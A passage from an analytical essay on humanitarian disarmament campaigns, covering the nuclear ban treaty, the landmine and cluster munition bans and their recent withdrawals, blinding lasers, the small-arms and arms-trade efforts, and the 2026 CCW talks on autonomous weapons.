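The best early sign that a ban without the armed states might work came from the treaty's opponents. American officials said publicly that the ban would not affect countries outside it, but in a leaked October 2016 memo they warned NATO allies that it could have "wide-ranging" effects on their security relationships. The memo shows that the United States took the risk seriously, although the allies may have stayed out partly because of such warnings.

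CSIS also cites the 1925 Geneva Protocol as a precedent. The Protocol banned only the use of poison gas and germ weapons, but later conventions required states to destroy them. CSIS wrongly describes it as a ban without any of the states that held the weapons, which would make it a very close parallel to the nuclear ban. Britain, France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all produced gas weapons, and all had joined by 1930. Armed states helped to write the rule and accepted it early on, even if many of them kept the right to retaliate. Even so, the chemical weapons treaty took until 1993.

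### Pressure on the allies

If ICAN's theory is right, friendly governments under the American nuclear umbrella should be the first to move toward a ban. Several did, but they later backed away.

Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, seven years before it joined NATO. The American defence secretary, Jim Mattis, reportedly warned his Swedish counterpart that signing would damage military cooperation. A government inquiry advised against joining the treaty in January 2019, and that July the government announced that it would not sign.

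Norway hosted the first conference on the human effects of nuclear weapons in March 2013, but a more conservative government took office that autumn and became less supportive of a ban. A Norwegian review in 2018 concluded that joining the ban treaty would conflict with the country's duties as a NATO member. The Dutch parliament pressed a reluctant government to attend the treaty negotiations. The Netherlands was the only NATO member there, and it voted against the treaty because it considered the text incompatible with NATO membership and too weak on verification.

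Germany went furthest after the treaty took effect. The coalition that formed in late 2021 promised to observe the members' meetings, and it did so in 2022 and 2023 while ruling out joining the treaty. Norway also observed both meetings, but neither country attended the third, in March 2025. Arms Control Today reported that 55 states parties and 31 observers attended, and that Japan was absent despite strong pressure at home.

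American warnings are only part of the explanation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, governments that feared Russia valued American nuclear protection more. The treaty was meant to change what allies thought of that protection, but so far the war has influenced them much more. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) lists Australia, another ally, as undecided. It counts 33 of 45 Asian states as members, signatories or other supporters, but Asia's five nuclear-armed countries all oppose the treaty, as do Japan and South Korea.

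The campaign has also divided governments that used to work together on disarmament. Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands had long pressed the nuclear powers for cuts alongside countries such as Austria, Ireland and Mexico. The treaty forced them to choose between those partners and their military alliances. The split was milder than the one over cloning, since neither group proposed a rival treaty.

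### What arguments do to public support

Much of ICAN's strategy depends on voters, and two survey experiments tested how firmly they support the treaty. Most participants saw an argument against it before saying whether their country should join.

For the Japanese experiment, Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. They put the question straight away to 260 of them, and 75 per cent wanted Japan to join, 17.7 per cent did not, and 7.3 per cent were undecided. The other participants first read one of four messages:

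- The treaty might weaken the American nuclear umbrella that protects Japan.
- It has no effective way to verify disarmament.
- It might damage the older Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- Seventy-four per cent of other participants opposed it, which was untrue, as the researchers explained afterwards.

None of the messages made a significant difference, and support stayed between 72 and 75 per cent in every group.

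For the American experiment, Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, used similar messages with 1,219 people, and opinion moved a good deal. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023) reanalysed the data in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)* and got the same results:

| Message against the treaty | Change in support, Japan | Change in support, United States |
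|---|---|---|
| Security | not significant | down 17.0 points |
| Weak verification | not significant | down 19.1 points |
| Harm to the Non-Proliferation Treaty | not significant | down 8.4 points |
| Other people oppose it | not significant | down 10.4 points |

The two largest American effects are solid. The drop of 8.4 points is about twice its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, so it is only borderline significant. When Daarstad and colleagues classified voters' party loyalties differently, the effect of other people's opposition shrank to 8.0 points, which is also borderline. Before any argument, 72.3 per cent of the American women and 57.9 per cent of the men supported joining. The security argument cut women's support by 27.6 points and men's by 7.5.

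With about 260 people in each group, the Japanese experiment could easily have missed a fall of five points, but not one of 17 or 19. So the finding that Japanese opinion is much firmer is sound. The level of support is less certain, partly because the survey began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, when disarmament is much in the news. Japan's public broadcaster, NHK, found 65.9 per cent support the same year. A later poll of 2,000 people by ROLES, a research programme at the University of Tokyo, found only about half in favour, although it let people answer that they neither agreed nor disagreed.

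The Japanese result may be the more discouraging of the two for the campaign. Most Japanese voters want to join the ban, and the government's arguments do not change their minds, yet the government has not joined. Baron and colleagues expected this gap between voters and government to force Japan's leaders to reconsider, or at least to send observers. Voters apparently do not rank the issue high enough to make the government risk its alliance over it.

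In the United States, the messages worked mainly by raising practical doubts. Herzog and colleagues found that the messages had little effect on people's opposition to nuclear arms. Americans told that the treaty lacked verification still disliked the weapons, but fewer wanted to give them up under this treaty. Campaigners for a ban could therefore expect to gain more support by addressing verification than by presenting further evidence of the horrors of nuclear war.

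### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and New START

The most common objection to the ban is that it damages the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which nearly every country without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons promised to pursue disarmament. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* summarises critics' argument that the ban is divisive and could deepen the disputes already holding up progress in other forums. Some critics also fear that governments might treat membership of the ban as a substitute for the older treaty's inspections.

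Supporters reply that the ban carries out the disarmament promise that the five recognized nuclear powers never kept. The ban treaty reaffirms the Non-Proliferation Treaty in its preamble and obliges members to keep their existing inspection agreements. No government has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it joined the ban.

The claim about division is harder to test, but the review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, normally held every five years, offer some evidence. The last three ended without an agreed document. In 2015, two years before the ban existed, the dispute was over a plan for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages on the Ukrainian nuclear power plant that its troops had occupied.

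The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May. Flatoff and Kimball, who reported from it, write that the main obstacle was a sentence declaring that Iran could never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on it, but Iran refused it and also objected that the drafters had removed a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and never put the text forward for adoption.

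The armed states had reasons to resist disarmament commitments even without the ban. The five in the nonproliferation talks worked together to remove the more specific commitments from the draft. Arab News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail* reports that a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate a new treaty on their arsenals was also dropped. The ban's supporters kept working in these talks. Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, all members of the ban, belong to a group of six that complained afterwards that the nuclear powers had shown too little flexibility. But the ban had not given its supporters much extra influence in the talks. The news agency IPS found only a few references to it in the final draft.

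New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no binding agreement restricts the two largest arsenals. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, during the war in Ukraine, and later proposed that both countries keep to the limits for another year. The United States did not accept. It wanted talks that included China, but China's delegate told the review conference that his country had "no interest" in them.

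Nobody appears to have shown that the ban treaty contributed to either failure. Only the United States and Russia could have saved New START, and no member of the ban took part in their talks. The ban's members did not cause the deadlock at the review conference. Two other weaker measures that disarmament groups have wanted for decades, the comprehensive test ban and a treaty to end production of bomb material, had stalled long before 2017, which suggests that the ban is not what held them back.

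There is little evidence that the ban has restrained the armed states. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the General Assembly told the ban's members in November 2026 that he expected the number to grow. So far the campaigners have succeeded in getting a treaty adopted. The International Human Rights Clinic's *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide based on interviews with fourteen campaigners, cites the adoption as proof that breakthroughs are possible when the nuclear powers are deadlocked. That is fair, but governments with no nuclear weapons could adopt the treaty without giving anything up.

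The members held their own first review conference from 30 November to 4 December 2026. They adopted a declaration against what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to a Jiji Press report, *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they also agreed to set up a way to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. The members can help victims without the armed states, and this may prove to be the treaty's most direct benefit.

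## What states did after the landmine and cluster munition bans

Unlike the nuclear ban's members, many members of the landmine and cluster munition bans had large stockpiles to destroy. By late 2025, 94 members of the Mine Ban Treaty had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025), a summary of the ban campaigners' yearly report. Greece and Ukraine still held stocks long after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. Finland and Bangladesh each kept more than 12,000 mines for training, although several governments had understood the treaty to allow one or two thousand.

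Members of the cluster munition treaty have now destroyed all the stocks they declared, which Mines Action Canada (2026) puts at 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million bomblets. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Draft Review Document on the implementation of the Lausanne Action Plan* (2026) lists 41 members that had stocks to destroy. Fifteen of them finished before the treaty bound them. They may have already decided to scrap the weapons, as Downs and colleagues would expect, or they may have acted early because they meant to join.

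Finland and Poland are better evidence that a ban can make governments give up something they value. Finland finished destroying a million mines in 2015, and Poland destroyed more than a million by 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). Both countries now plan to make mines again. They may have valued mines less when Russia seemed less dangerous, but without the treaty they would probably still have had many of them in 2022.

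Members have also mostly stopped using the weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member since governments adopted the treaty in 2008. The record on mines is worse. Ukraine has used mines against Russia while still a member. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, a fellow member, of laying new mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. Rebel groups, which the mine treaty does not directly bind, laid mines in ten member states between mid-2024 and October 2025.

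### Cleared land and casualties

Deminers cleared about 163 square kilometres and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines in 2025, according to the Mines Advisory Group's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). Members of the Mine Ban Treaty accounted for 95 per cent of the cleared land, although they make up only about 32 of the 57 states and territories that Landmine Monitor listed as mined.

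The legal duty to clear mines probably explains part of this gap, but so does funding. The United States was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024. Much of the clearance in member states therefore depended on a non-member, and the freeze on American foreign aid in February 2025 disrupted some of it.

Clearance has been much slower than the treaty's drafters intended. The International Human Rights Clinic counts 32 members that have finished clearing their land. Members had hoped to finish everywhere by 2025, but only five completed the work between 2014 and late 2025. Most of those still clearing had been working for at least 20 years, though the original deadline was 10.

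The ICRC credits the treaty with having "dramatically reduced casualties". The campaigners' figures support this for the treaty's first 15 years, when recorded casualties fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about ten a day in 2013. But MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, or 19 a day, which was 10 per cent more than in 2024 and the highest total since 2020. These counts include casualties from unexploded bombs and shells as well as mines, so they only roughly measure the effect of the ban on anti-personnel mines.

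About half of the 2025 casualties were in two countries that never joined the landmine ban. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives 1,891 in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where people were returning to mined land after the Assad government fell. The rise in casualties from factory-made anti-personnel mines, the weapon campaigners set out to abolish, is more worrying for the ban. These casualties tripled between 2020 and 2024, to 1,540, the most since 2011.

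Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025, 927 of them in Ukraine, which has never joined the treaty banning these weapons. Attacks caused 946 of the casualties, and leftover bomblets caused the rest. Countries outside the treaty carried out the attacks that investigators could attribute, so destroying members' stockpiles could not have prevented them.

### American policy after 1997

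The United States is the best place to look for spillover, because it stayed out of both treaties while most of its allies joined. Its policy on landmines has changed direction several times since President Clinton's order of September 1997:

| Date | Administration | Policy on anti-personnel mines |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Clinton | Aim to stop using even self-destructing mines outside Korea by 2003 |
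| 2014 | Obama | No use outside Korea, and no new production |
| 2020 | Trump | Commanders may use self-destructing mines anywhere in exceptional circumstances |
| 2022 | Biden | No use outside Korea again |
| December 2025 | Trump | No geographic limit, with commanders deciding where and when |

The 2014 and 2022 policies brought the United States close to the treaty's rules without a treaty obligation, which is the effect a stigma should have. But each Republican administration in the table undid its Democratic predecessor's policy. Campaigners had persuaded one of the two main parties, but the stigma was so weak that the other could ignore it without consequences.

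American practice changed much less than official policy. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, notes that the United States used anti-personnel mines only once after the treaty, in Afghanistan in 2002, made no new ones and exported none until 2024. The 2020 rules allowed commanders to use mines, but Abramson records no use under them, so official policy at the time cannot be the main reason for the restraint.

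The treaty also cannot be the whole reason for American restraint, since the export moratorium dates from 1992. American forces had little use for mines in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they were mostly moving through territory or patrolling it, not holding a line against a large army. Mines would have endangered their own soldiers and the civilians whose support they needed. The army thought it might need mines most in Korea, and even the presidents most sympathetic to the ban exempted Korea from their restrictions.

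The clearest test of American restraint came in 2024, when Ukraine, which the United States was arming, badly needed to slow Russia's advance. In November and December, President Biden approved two shipments of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine as a "limited exception" to his own administration's policy. Ukraine was a member of the Mine Ban Treaty and broke it by accepting them.

The administration had waited almost three years after the invasion, but the delay is only weak evidence that the stigma still carried some weight. Washington also hesitated for a long time over tanks and long-range missiles, which no treaty forbids, because it feared provoking Russia.

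The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the latest change to American landmine policy in a memo of 2 December 2025. American restraint on cluster munitions is also weakening. In September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to make them for the United States, although Israel had announced in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. Handicap International (2026) reports that the State Department told Congress in August 2026 of a planned transfer of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

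### Russia, China and India

Russia has the world's largest stockpile of anti-personnel mines, according to ICDS, an Estonian defence think tank. Its forces built a defensive line more than 800 kilometres long in southern Ukraine, with dense minefields that helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Nothing in its conduct since 2022 suggests that the Mine Ban Treaty restrained it.

The 1996 limits bind Russia, but they did not stop it from mining Ukraine heavily either, though they were never meant to keep armies from laying mines in war. Russia's conduct gives little support to either a ban or limits.

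China's conduct is harder to interpret because it has fought no large war since 1979. Landmine Monitor lists it among twelve countries that make anti-personnel mines or have not promised to stop, but knows of no current production. China regularly votes for the yearly UN resolution supporting the cluster munition ban, yet the campaigners found evidence that it was producing new cluster munitions in the year to mid-2026. Thailand also votes for the resolution, but it used cluster munitions against Cambodia in 2025. A government gives up almost nothing by voting for the resolution, so vote counts are weak evidence of spillover.

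During its 2001–2002 crisis with Pakistan, India laid mines along much of the border, although the Mine Ban Treaty was already in force and widely praised. It was one of the largest mining operations in decades. Landmine Monitor lists India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea as the four countries that appear to be actively making or developing anti-personnel mines.

Most governments outside the Mine Ban Treaty do not use mines. Landmine Monitor reported that four of the 31 then outside it used them between mid-2024 and October 2025: Myanmar, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Campaigners reasonably regard the other 27's restraint as a sign that mines have become disreputable, but it is weak evidence, because few of those governments were fighting a war in which mines would have helped.

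Production of cluster munitions suggests that the change in state behavior has spread little beyond treaty members. UN News (2025) reports that 18 countries have stopped making the weapons, all of which except Argentina have joined the treaty. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) argues that the stigma reaches further, citing protests by Israel and Cambodia, both outside the treaty, when others allegedly used cluster munitions against them. But any government may protest when its territory is bombed, whatever the weapon, and Israel has since resumed making cluster munitions.

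Spillover (*s* in the earlier formula) therefore seems to be small, and smallest among the governments that do the most harm. A real effect is most plausible in the United States, but nobody has separated the treaty's influence from the country's other reasons for restraint.

### The withdrawals

Lithuania left the cluster munition treaty on 6 March 2025. It was the first state to withdraw from a multilateral treaty that bans a whole class of weapons on humanitarian grounds. Of the countries that then left the landmine treaty, only Lithuania had joined the cluster munition treaty.

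Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty as well. The three Baltic states notified the UN on 27 June, Finland in July and Poland on 20 August. Each withdrawal took effect six months after notice. Poland's was the last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). All five governments cited Russia's war against Ukraine as their reason.

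The landmine treaty had 166 members before five states left. Lebanon has since joined, so the total in late 2026 is 162. The cluster munition treaty has 112 members.

The five left when they did partly because the treaty bars members from leaving during a war. ICDS explains that they saw this rule had kept Ukraine from leaving, and they left while they still lawfully could. The rule was meant to keep members in, but it encouraged these five to leave before they knew whether they would need mines.

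A state can leave the treaty without using mines. The Baltic states are building a fortified belt along their borders with Russia and Belarus, but according to ICDS they would lay anti-personnel mines there only if fighting began. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines.

The withdrawals also weaken the pressure on Washington. In 2024 the United States was the only NATO member outside the Mine Ban Treaty, and now it is one of six. American officials who want to keep mines can point to allies who agree with them.

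Other members objected mildly. Meeting in Geneva in December 2025, they expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this response was too weak. The treaty has no penalty for leaving, and several delegations sympathised with the departing states' fears.

### Ukraine's suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw from the Mine Ban Treaty, so in July 2025 it told the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty has no clause on suspension, and Ukraine relied instead on general international law. It said that the circumstances of the war did not exist, and could not have been foreseen, when it signed and ratified the treaty.

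ICDS reads this as an appeal to Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state suspend or leave a treaty when a fundamental change of circumstances has radically transformed its obligations. The argument is weak here because the ban treaty was written to restrain armies in war, including during an invasion, and it would forbid little if a large war were enough to suspend it.

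At the Geneva meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, the other members affirmed that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and called on Ukraine to keep engaging with them. Ukraine is formally still a member but is fighting with the mines it promised to give up. Its foreign ministry says that Russia's mass use of mines had given it an advantage over Ukraine.

### Would an exception have kept them in?

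One reading of these events is that the ban was too strict to last, because a threatened government had to either give up mines completely or leave the treaty. If members could have kept self-destructing mines, the five states might have stayed, and would still have to report their stocks and answer other members' questions about them.

The five states copied one another in withdrawing, and all gave notice within eight weeks, even though refusing all exceptions was supposed to stop governments from copying one another's excuses.

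It is less clear that an exception would have done better. A clause for countries under attack would have covered Ukraine, but not the five states that left, which wanted to buy and store mines before any war began. Keeping them in would have required an exception for peacetime preparation by any government that felt threatened. India, Pakistan and both Koreas could have claimed it too. Some of them might have joined on those terms, but the ban on stockpiling would have meant very little, and Finland and Poland would have had no reason to destroy their two million mines.

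The withdrawals can also be read as a response to one war. The International Human Rights Clinic advises campaigners to explain setbacks as the acts of particular states rather than the collapse of a norm. The record supports this, since by December 2026 no state outside north-eastern Europe had left. Lebanon joined despite its long conflict with Israel, which is a much better sign for the ban than Tonga or the Marshall Islands joining in 2025.

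The figure of 162 members overstates the treaty's strength, though, because most of them do not fear an invasion. Before the withdrawals, eight members had a land border with Russia, including its ally Belarus. Of the other seven, five have left and Ukraine has suspended its membership, so only Norway still accepts the treaty in full. Norway shows that a country that fears Russia can stay in the treaty, but it is only one country, and its short Arctic border is easier to defend without mines than the plains of Poland or Lithuania.

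Both readings are partly right, but the pattern around Russia matters more than the number of members. For many years the landmine ban changed what governments did, even in countries that valued the weapon. It has held up poorly wherever a member expected to face a large army that uses mines freely.

Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have left the landmine ban but still belong to the CCW's 1996 protocol, so their main treaty rules on landmines are now the limits that campaigners had thought too weak.

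## Blinding lasers, small arms and autonomous weapons

The landmine and cluster munition campaigns both won treaties, so three campaigns with more mixed results are a useful check on their methods. In October 1995 governments banned a type of laser weapon through the CCW, the consensus forum that failed to ban landmines seven months later. Campaigners on small arms asked for limits from the start. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots closely copied the landmine campaign but has not won a treaty in the 13 years since its launch.

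### Blinding lasers: a narrow ban by consensus

Armies use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and train soldiers. A strong enough beam can also wreck a tank's optical sensors and blind its crew. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, report that about thirty countries had taken a military interest in lasers since the mid-1960s. Diplomats who discussed blinding lasers in the 1970s treated them as weapons of the future, less urgent than napalm. Some people also thought it better to blind a soldier than to kill one.

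Sweden and Switzerland began to pursue a ban on blinding lasers in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of technical, medical and legal experts. It argued that laser blindness was permanent and untreatable, and so amounted to unnecessary suffering, which the laws of war already prohibited. It did not try to stir up the public or shame governments. Human Rights Watch and other groups joined later. The United States dropped its opposition to a ban, adopted its own policy against using the weapons and became a leading supporter of the ban.

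The main dispute was over intent. France and Germany wanted to prohibit blinding as a method of war, whatever device an army used, while Britain and the United States wanted to prohibit only weapons built to blind people permanently. The Americans prevailed in a closed meeting.

The resulting protocol forbids states to use or transfer lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, or to an eye with ordinary glasses. It still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, as well as range-finders and anti-sensor lasers that blind someone incidentally, although armies must take feasible precautions against this. It also seems to allow weapons that could blind only people looking through binoculars or gunsights. The protocol is not a total ban, because it does not forbid states to make or keep blinding lasers.

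The narrow wording largely explains why the countries with advanced lasers agreed to the ban. They kept all the lasers they relied on and gave up a weapon that few armies had in service. The ban also protected their own troops. Rosert and Sauer point out that it is the only modern weapons ban meant to protect soldiers.

The demand for a ban did shift the US position, and it neither split the supporters nor lost them a weaker agreement, since France and Germany accepted the narrower text. But the success was modest. Armies have not made blinding lasers an ordinary weapon since 1995, though they might not have done so anyway. The case shows that a consensus forum can produce a ban when the definition excludes equipment that powerful states value. The cluster munition talks, where no state had a veto, could ban far more of the weapons already in arsenals.

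### Small arms: a campaign for limits

Every country's soldiers and police carry rifles or pistols, and many countries let civilians own guns, so a demand to ban small arms outright would have failed. The groups that formed the International Action Network on Small Arms in the late 1990s asked governments to control the trade instead.

In July 2001 a UN conference adopted a Programme of Action against the illicit trade in small arms. It calls on governments to mark weapons, keep records, guard their stocks and destroy surpluses, but it is not legally binding. The campaign had asked for far less than a total ban, but the conference worked by consensus, so one country could still weaken the result. The United States refused to accept any limits on civilian ownership or any ban on supplying groups other than governments, and delegates dropped both ideas.

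Campaigners then pressed for a binding treaty on arms exports, covering tanks and aircraft as well as small arms. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen compare Britain's support for this effort to Canada's role on landmines and Norway's on cluster munitions. The final conference, in March 2013, also needed consensus, which Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked. Supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Arms Trade Treaty took effect in December 2014.

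The Arms Trade Treaty does not ban any weapon. A member must refuse an export if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. In other cases it must weigh the risk of serious abuses and refuse if that risk is "overriding". Each government judges its own sales, so it has wide discretion. Britain, a member, went on licensing arms to Saudi Arabia for most of the war in Yemen.

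The Arms Trade Treaty, which sets limits, recruited powerful states somewhat better than the landmine and cluster munition bans did, but it should have done much better if limits attract the powerful states that bans drive away. China, which has joined neither ban, joined the treaty in 2020. Russia and India abstained in the 2013 vote and have stayed out. The United States signed but never ratified, and President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not become a member. The treaty's supporters also had to leave the consensus forum to get it adopted, even though they were seeking limits rather than a ban.

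Researchers who have compared these campaigns give little weight to the choice between bans and limits. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen group small arms with landmines and cluster munitions as the three early campaigns of the period. Besides the professional networks already mentioned, they stress timing, since new campaigns tended to start when people and money became free. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, whose research Rosert and Sauer cite, stresses the backing of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC. Rules followed on small arms, which both organisations took up, but not on depleted uranium, a dense metal used in armour-piercing shells, which both neglected. Erickson, as noted earlier, points to the end of the Cold War. These studies mostly explain why governments took up a subject, so they leave open whether demanding a ban makes the eventual rules stricter.

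### The landmine model and "killer robots"

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched in London on 23 April 2013, when a human-shaped robot handed out "#bankillerrobots" bumper stickers in Parliament Square. The campaign wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone deployed them, according to The Cipher Brief, a security news site.

The resemblance to the landmine campaign was deliberate. According to *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (Horowitz and Macdonald, 2017), ten groups formed the coalition in 2012. Several were veterans of the landmine campaign, and Jody Williams, who had helped lead that campaign, was also a leader of the new one. By 2020 the coalition had 160 member groups in 66 countries.

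Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the choice of target puzzling. The weapon had no identifiable victims, no government was sponsoring a ban, and campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosives in towns were already drawing on the same activists. They argue that competition to own an issue can lead groups to start campaigns that lack money and political support and divert attention from other causes. If so, a demand can crowd out other campaigns as well as weaker treaties.

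Rosert and Sauer make the fullest case that the landmine model is a poor fit for autonomous weapons. They are sympathetic critics, since Sauer belongs to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a scholars' group that helped start the debate. They think the campaign has recruited allies and informed diplomats well but has presented the problem in the wrong way.

Landmines are easy to identify, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, and soldiers may switch it on for one task and off for another. A treaty therefore has no clear category of weapons to outlaw. Some air defence systems have fired without a human decision for decades, and the Harpy, a drone that circles until it finds a target, already selects and attacks by itself. Horowitz and Macdonald add that some guided missiles arguably do so too, while the British government counted as autonomous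 only systems with advanced cognitive abilities. A ban would cover many existing weapons under a broad definition and almost none under the British one. Horowitz and Macdonald think campaigners against autonomous weapons would fail if they sought agreement on a ban first and left the definition for later, as the landmine campaign could.

This also makes stigma harder to create. Mines tear off limbs and lasers blind, but an autonomous weapon may fire the same missile as a piloted aircraft, cause the same wound, and look identical to a remotely controlled weapon. In 2020 the campaign had no photographs of victims like those that had shaken governments in the 1990s.

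Rosert and Sauer are also wary of the campaign's main legal argument, that machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Some machines may learn to do so at least as well as people can, and the argument would then fail. The phrase "killer robots" attracts attention but makes the subject sound like science fiction. That lets opponents call the talks premature, as diplomats did with lasers in the 1970s.

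They therefore advise campaigners to argue mainly that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity, because better technology cannot answer that objection. They also advise focusing less on listing forbidden machines and more on a positive obligation for every state to keep human control over the use of force. Governments would then no longer need to agree on whether the Harpy, for example, is a "killer robot". They would ask whether the people who launched it had controlled where, when and against what it could strike.

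They also advised the campaign to stay in the CCW and try to change how it makes decisions. The CCW decides by consensus out of tradition, and its founding treaty does not require it. They thought leaving was premature because only about 30 states supported a ban in 2020, mostly from the global South, and no influential government had taken the lead as Canada had on landmines. They estimated that setting off a cascade would take roughly a third of all states, or about 65.

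The weakest part of the proposal is that a duty of "meaningful human control" moves the argument over definitions to the word "meaningful", as Horowitz and Macdonald had already objected. A better framing also doesn't address what they consider potentially the most important difference from landmines, which is that most major armies could do without mines by the 1990s. Autonomous weapons might stop a swarm of missiles too fast for human operators, or keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link, and no government wants to give up those abilities while a rival keeps them.

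### From a ban to a two-part treaty

The campaigners largely agreed on a duty to maintain human control but still wanted a ban. In March 2019, a year before Rosert and Sauer published, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019) told a CCW meeting that it wanted a treaty that would prohibit weapons without meaningful human control and establish such control as a principle. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that the campaign had begun to adopt their idea.

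Human Rights Watch answered the charge of copying old models by arguing that a treaty could draw on earlier law and did not need "an entirely new approach". It proposed rules for every weapon that selects and attacks targets based on sensor readings. States would have a general duty to keep control of these weapons, and would ban some and regulate others. This proposal answers much of the criticism about categories, because being autonomous would no longer make a weapon illegal.

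The ICRC moved the same way, and by 2021 it was asking for a treaty that combined prohibitions and regulations. *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), a guide for policymakers by Stop Killer Robots, notes this with approval. The campaign's *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) described a "two-tier" approach as the common understanding that years of CCW talks had produced.

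Stop Killer Robots' *Our policies* explains what "meaningful" human control would require. The treaty would prohibit, for instance, a system whose users could not limit where or how long it operated, or one that could change its type of target during an operation without human approval. Human Rights Watch and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also want to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Other systems would stay legal but regulated, so the demand is now for a partial ban.

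Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* still blames a "ban or bust" mentality for holding back progress. That fairly describes the slogans, and the coalition has kept its name, but it no longer describes the treaty campaigners are asking for.

The campaign changed its demand without splitting, and support grew. In September 2025, 42 countries said they were ready to negotiate from a draft that the CCW's expert group had been working on under a Dutch chair. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 a year later. By November 2026, Stop Killer Robots claimed that 130 countries favoured a binding instrument. That figure can't be compared directly with the 30 countries of 2020, because those 30 had endorsed a ban, while a government can support a "binding instrument" that prohibits very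 little. The fighting in Ukraine, where armies were testing increasingly autonomous drones, also made the subject more urgent.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) asked the CCW's review conference to open 25 days of negotiations and finish a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer then proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. A Human Rights Watch official told Reuters that Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate a text without first deciding whether it would be binding.

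The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a nonbinding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the US working paper of 4 November. The United States argued that governments could adopt and update voluntary rules faster as the technology changed, and that a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it. It also said nobody had shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians.

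The point about speed is reasonable for a technology that changes every few months. The complaint about separate regimes is odd, because in 2011 the United States urged the CCW to adopt a binding protocol on cluster munitions for states outside the ban. One difference is that a stricter treaty on cluster munitions already existed by then, which gave the United States a reason to offer an alternative. There is no such treaty on autonomous weapons.

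Russia said less in public about what it wanted. Jurist reports that it raised procedural objections, argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, and cited an earlier Russian paper on balancing humanitarian concerns against defence interests. According to Løvold, it blocked the agenda on the opening Monday, and its chief delegate reportedly said later that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. A senior Western diplomat had predicted in The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) that Russia would also try to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking.

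Under the compromise of 21 November, the expert group has two years to draft an instrument and will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The member states will then decide by consensus, so the United States and Russia can block a treaty as easily as they blocked a mandate for one.

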